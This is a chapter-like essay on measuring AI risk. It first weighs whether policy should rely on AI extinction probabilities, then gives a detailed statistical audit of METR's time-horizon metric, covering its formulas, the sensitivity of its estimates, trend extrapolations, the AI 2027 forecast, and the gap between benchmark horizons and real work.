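### Should policy use extinction probabilities?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and no other set of events is similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate the probability from theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts using known laws and observed orbits, but no theory of comparable quality exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling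 turned into a number.

They think good forecasters' records don't justify such judgements, because those records come from questions that resolve often and soon. The arithmetic of scoring rules supports this view. Telling 0.1% from 1% takes a few hundred similar questions, and nobody would be left to check the score if even one of them ended in human extinction. They also argue that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject.

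Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, goes further and places AI forecasts in a tradition of computer-based predictions of doom that includes the population models of the 1970s. He writes that computers give such predictions "illusory objectivity". Those earlier predictions failed, which is a good reason to distrust an extrapolated curve, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe, since a badly supported prediction can still come true.

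The usual reply, already made for expert elicitation, is that decisions imply probabilities even if nobody writes them down. Suppose that delaying a new model would cost €10 billion and eliminate the chance of a catastrophe that would cost €10 trillion. The delay is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.1%. A regulator who weighs only these costs and refuses the delay is acting as if the chance were lower.

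Replacing numbers with words makes disagreement harder to see. In 1951, a group of American intelligence analysts agreed to report a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who had helped write the report, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The EU Code's example of a harm rated "unlikely" could cause the same confusion.

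Stating one's beliefs is valuable, as this reply says, but doesn't make them accurate. A decision also implies much less than a forecast does, because a regulator who refuses the delay is committed only to a chance below 0.1%, not to a particular figure. An unreliable estimate can therefore be good enough if the whole plausible range lies on one side of the threshold. If careful people put the chance anywhere between 1% and 20%, the delay is worth it on every estimate, so they don't need to agree on a number.

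The estimates for Carlsmith's argument fall on both sides of 0.1% and of almost any other threshold a regulator might use, and their average would depend mostly on who took part. In that situation, Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is the better guide, and the case is stronger for measures that don't depend on these estimates. For example, harms that already occur can justify incident reporting and better protection against cyberattacks. Incident reporting also supplies the record of near misses that later estimates would need.

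## A full audit of one metric: METR's time horizon

The time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI capability. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, introduced it in March 2025 with a chart of time horizons against release dates. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development. METR publishes its code and results, so outsiders can check most parts of the metric.

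### From tasks to hours

The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than 20 hours. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the same tasks as the AI models, as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5.

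Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success probability = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any probability p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, h was 137 minutes. At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is 137 minutes whatever β is. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, which implies a β of about 0.815:

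137 × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.815) = 137 × 0.25^1.227 = 25 minutes

The same curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance on a 10-minute task and a 9% chance on a 40-hour task.

GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes is based on how long tasks take people. GPT-5 itself would probably spend less time on a task of that length, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success on a particular task of that length may be far from 50%.

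### Where the task lengths come from

The AI results are measurements, but 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates, because METR had no reliable human times for those tasks. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry compared estimates with successful human attempts at the same tasks and concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 4 hours could therefore easily take 1 hour or 16. A single timed attempt is within a factor of three 80% of the time, and averaging several attempts reduces the error.

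Most of the longer tasks, which matter most for the newest models, have no human timings. The longest listed times also tend to be too high, because tasks whose times someone overestimated are more likely to be among them. Barry's rough correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

METR's exclusion of failed human attempts has the opposite effect, lowering the estimated horizons. If an engineer gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, but METR leaves the attempt out because people often failed for unrelated reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failures, and horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

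The rate of growth is much less sensitive to these choices. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The estimate could be wrong by more if the errors depend on task length, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

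The choice of people also affects what an hour means. METR's professionals see each task for the first time, so a 2-hour task is one a new hire could do in 2 hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

### One model, several horizons

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon on METR's list. Barry's note shows how much that figure changes under other reasonable choices.

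| Change | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Roughly 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |

METR had already corrected an error in its fitting program that month. One term had made all the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry also tried about a dozen other curves and fitting methods. The reasonable ones gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and about 2 for its 80% horizon.

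Barry suspects that the drop to 7 hours mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result. Almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over its predecessor on the published tasks came from a few machine-learning problems that involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is good at such problems in general. The drop also looks like a sign that the model had seen the published tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

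The last row of the table shows a flaw in the formula. Changing a few failures on very easy tasks to successes makes the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. The failures had forced the curve to slope gently, so it crossed 50% later. Without them, the curve can stay high for longer and then fall steeply, which almost doubles the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon therefore breaks Piorkowski, Hind and Richards's rule that a metric should improve when the model improves.

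METR's confidence intervals are wide enough to cover most of these changes, so when news reports rank two models by their horizons, the difference is often noise. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

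### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

Task lengths are on a ratio scale, but a 10-hour task isn't necessarily twice as hard for an AI system as a 5-hour one, and each doubling of the horizon isn't necessarily an equal gain in ability. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to the results of 26 AI systems. They found that tasks hardly get more difficult as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A system that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement.

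They tested their method by cross-validation, leaving out about a fifth of the 79 families of similar tasks each time. They compared their two models with a straight-line method under four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks, and both models did better in all 12 comparisons. The straight-line method was already a strong baseline, since it did better than METR's usual method in 11 of the 12.

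Most of the improvement came from older points on the chart, for systems from around the time of GPT-4 with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The estimates for the latest and strongest systems barely changed, and for most individual systems there was too little data to establish an improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian also scored each system's ability without using human completion times. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where the hours it shows are misleading.

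The time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because AI systems see poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no correlation with how often a model succeeded, even though expensive jobs presumably take longer, and Kwa doesn't know why.

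### A half-life for AI agents

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler formula, the one physicists use for radioactive decay:

success probability = ½^(t ÷ h)

If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task takes a human, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount h, the agent's half-life. This model has only one parameter, and Ord found that it explained METR's early data well. For GPT-5, the half-life formula and METR's formula agree at 137 minutes and differ elsewhere.

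| Task length | METR's curve | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 0.0005% |

The difference in the last row matters for risk. Under the half-life formula, GPT-5 almost never completes a week-long task, while under METR's curve, it succeeds in one of every eleven attempts.

Later analyses favoured curves in which the failure rate falls with task length. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in 2026 and concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as it works through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the data either.

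The same reasoning applies to radioactive decay. A pure sample of one isotope has a single half-life because all its atoms are alike. A mixture of two isotopes has no single half-life, because the less stable one decays faster and leaves a remainder that decays more slowly. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's average success rate is then 59% on 1-hour tasks, 47% on 2-hour tasks and 41% on 3-hour tasks. If someone treats these as stages of a single task, the failure rate seems to fall from 41% in the first hour to 21% in the second and 11% in the third, even though it is constant on each task.

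Zhao proves more generally that if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task. GPT-5's ratio is 25 ÷ 137, or 0.18, so we can't tell from its curve which of the three is true.

Repeated attempts at the same task help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, two attempts at a 1-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at an equally tricky 2-hour task, because the agent faces two hours of risk either way. Likewise, the task length at which four attempts in a row succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which that length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's second conclusion.

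But even this inference assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a 1-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments on an artificial task whose steps a program could check one by one. Two open-weight language models each did the task at two lengths, one with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps in the longer version, mostly because it came with longer lists to read. Zhao didn't run the experiments on METR's tasks. Until someone does, METR's horizons are weak evidence about how an agent's failure rate changes while it works.

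### The trend and its predictions

METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) re-estimated recent models' horizons with the larger task suite, the long-run doubling time was still 196 days, but progress had sped up by then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a separate benchmark, using language models to estimate how long the tasks would take humans.

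By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. On 20 November it published a new suite with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

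These results allow an out-of-sample test of the earlier trends. The table starts from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 and extends each trend to 20 November 2026.

| Doubling time | Basis | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's long-run trend | 12 hours |
| 135 days | Pace of 2025 | 26 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 45 hours |

If a working week is 40 hours, the prediction from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of more than three. METR calculated the rate in the third row from the newer results, so that row isn't a prediction. The change of suite makes the comparison less exact but probably doesn't explain a gap this large, since Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours on the old suite in February.

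METR's paper also extrapolated the seven-month trend to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, in 2030. At the current pace, the horizon would reach that length in mid-2027.

Forecasters who expected faster growth did better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. The November figure is well above 24 hours but well below 100.

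The new suite also contains tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. When a program can mark a task, as in coding and mathematics, developers can train models on it by rewarding correct answers. This is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. A benchmark of automatically marked tasks will therefore tend to overestimate ability on other work.

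### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. One of its timeline models extrapolates METR's horizons until they are long enough for an AI system to replace the best programmers. This model gives substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

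A physicist who writes as "titotal" objected in June 2025 that this assumption largely determines the answer. If the first doubling takes D months, infinitely many doublings take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. The next table shows how long it takes to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year.

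| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 65 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 94 months | 43 months |

Starting from a horizon 60 times shorter delays the predicted date by two and a half years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only six months if doubling times shrink, so in the second case METR's measurements hardly affect the date. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past horizons badly and that little justification had been given for its shape.

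Eli Lifland, one of the authors, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He conceded a few mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them, but maintained that the criticism didn't overturn the main conclusion, that AI could plausibly match the best programmers by 2027. The authors chose the shape for a conceptual reason. A system that could do everything a person can would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity.

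Kwa calls this a good argument. It implies that growth must speed up at some point if people build such a system, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure or establish when the acceleration starts. Kwa says that in the same forecasters' later model, changing only the parameter for this acceleration can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

So far, time horizons at 80% success have grown more slowly than the scenario's curve. A reader of tdo's post noted that the curve reached 4 hours at the end of 2025, but Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, still thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario, because METR estimated in November that research at Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. Both claims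 can be true, because horizons measure performance on set tasks, while METR's estimate concerns the pace of a whole company's research.

### Horizons inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to report how well their agents do the work of their own staff, which is the most direct test of whether METR's horizons apply outside a benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to company figures from November reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished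 models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are far longer than the internal horizons at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he finds that they are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimate for the best model available on 1 September, 26.7 hours, is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, both shorter than the 25 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 a year earlier.

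Naam gets the long horizons in his comparison by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's measurements. The conversion adds its own error to the uncertainty in METR's figures. Barry's alternative curves changed the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of two, so the choice of curve alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

A more serious problem is that some real tasks may be impossible for any agent, for instance because the request is unclear or the agent lacks access to a file. Naam's critics have raised this point too. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but a company's records may contain many of them. The next table uses the slope of GPT-5's curve to show how much shorter horizons look when some tasks are impossible.

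| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 19% | 1.8 | 40 |
| 20% | 1.9 | No 80% horizon exists |

If 19% of OpenAI's internal tasks were impossible, that alone could produce a gap as large as Naam's. We don't know the actual share, and the factor isn't a good basis for a headline because it can go from 5.5 to 40 when the share rises by four percentage points.

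The 50% horizon is a better test because impossible tasks affect it much less. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Faisal reports a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is about 17 times as long. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI's agents may have run on other models, and the people who timed OpenAI's tasks probably knew the work better than METR's contractors did. But impossible tasks can explain only a factor of about two of the difference.

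Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons greatly exceed those for everyday research work, although 33 and 41 are not reliable estimates of the gap. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

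### From capability to risk

METR's data are good evidence of the rate of progress. Horizons on well-defined software tasks have grown from seconds to days since 2019, and errors of a factor of two or three in individual figures hardly affect a trend over that range. The data are much weaker evidence of one model's exact horizon, of horizons at a 99% success rate, or of performance on other kinds of work. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, to measure a 99% horizon.

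A time horizon does not measure risk, because it includes neither the probability of a harm nor its size. In the invented hospital example, a longer horizon may raise the chance that an attack succeeds, and perhaps the number of criminals who try, but it does not affect how well the hospital protects its records or how much harm a day without computers would do. Two companies could offer the same model with the same horizon, one with safeguards that stop most criminals and one with none. Defenders can also use a more capable model to find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them.

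The success rate that matters also depends on the harm. A company that wants an agent to run its payroll needs it to succeed almost every time, so even the 80% horizon overstates what the agent can be trusted to do. A criminal who can easily try again may need only one success. If attempts were independent, GPT-5's 9% success rate on 40-hour tasks would give a 90% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts. But Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an AI system's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Repetition therefore helps less than the simple calculation implies, by an amount that can't be determined from a single horizon.

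A short time horizon can support a claim that a model is safe. If an attack needs a week of skilled, uninterrupted work and a model fails at nearly every task longer than ten minutes, the model is unlikely to carry out the attack alone. This argument requires test tasks that resemble the attack and testers who get the best performance out of the model, and it weakens as horizons grow. A long horizon doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because a model that can do a week's work may still refuse to attack a hospital or lack the access it would need.

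The growth rate can help decide how often to repeat a risk assessment. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so an annual assessment could be badly out of date before the next one. SB 53 requires summaries every three months by default for models in internal use, and horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in that time.
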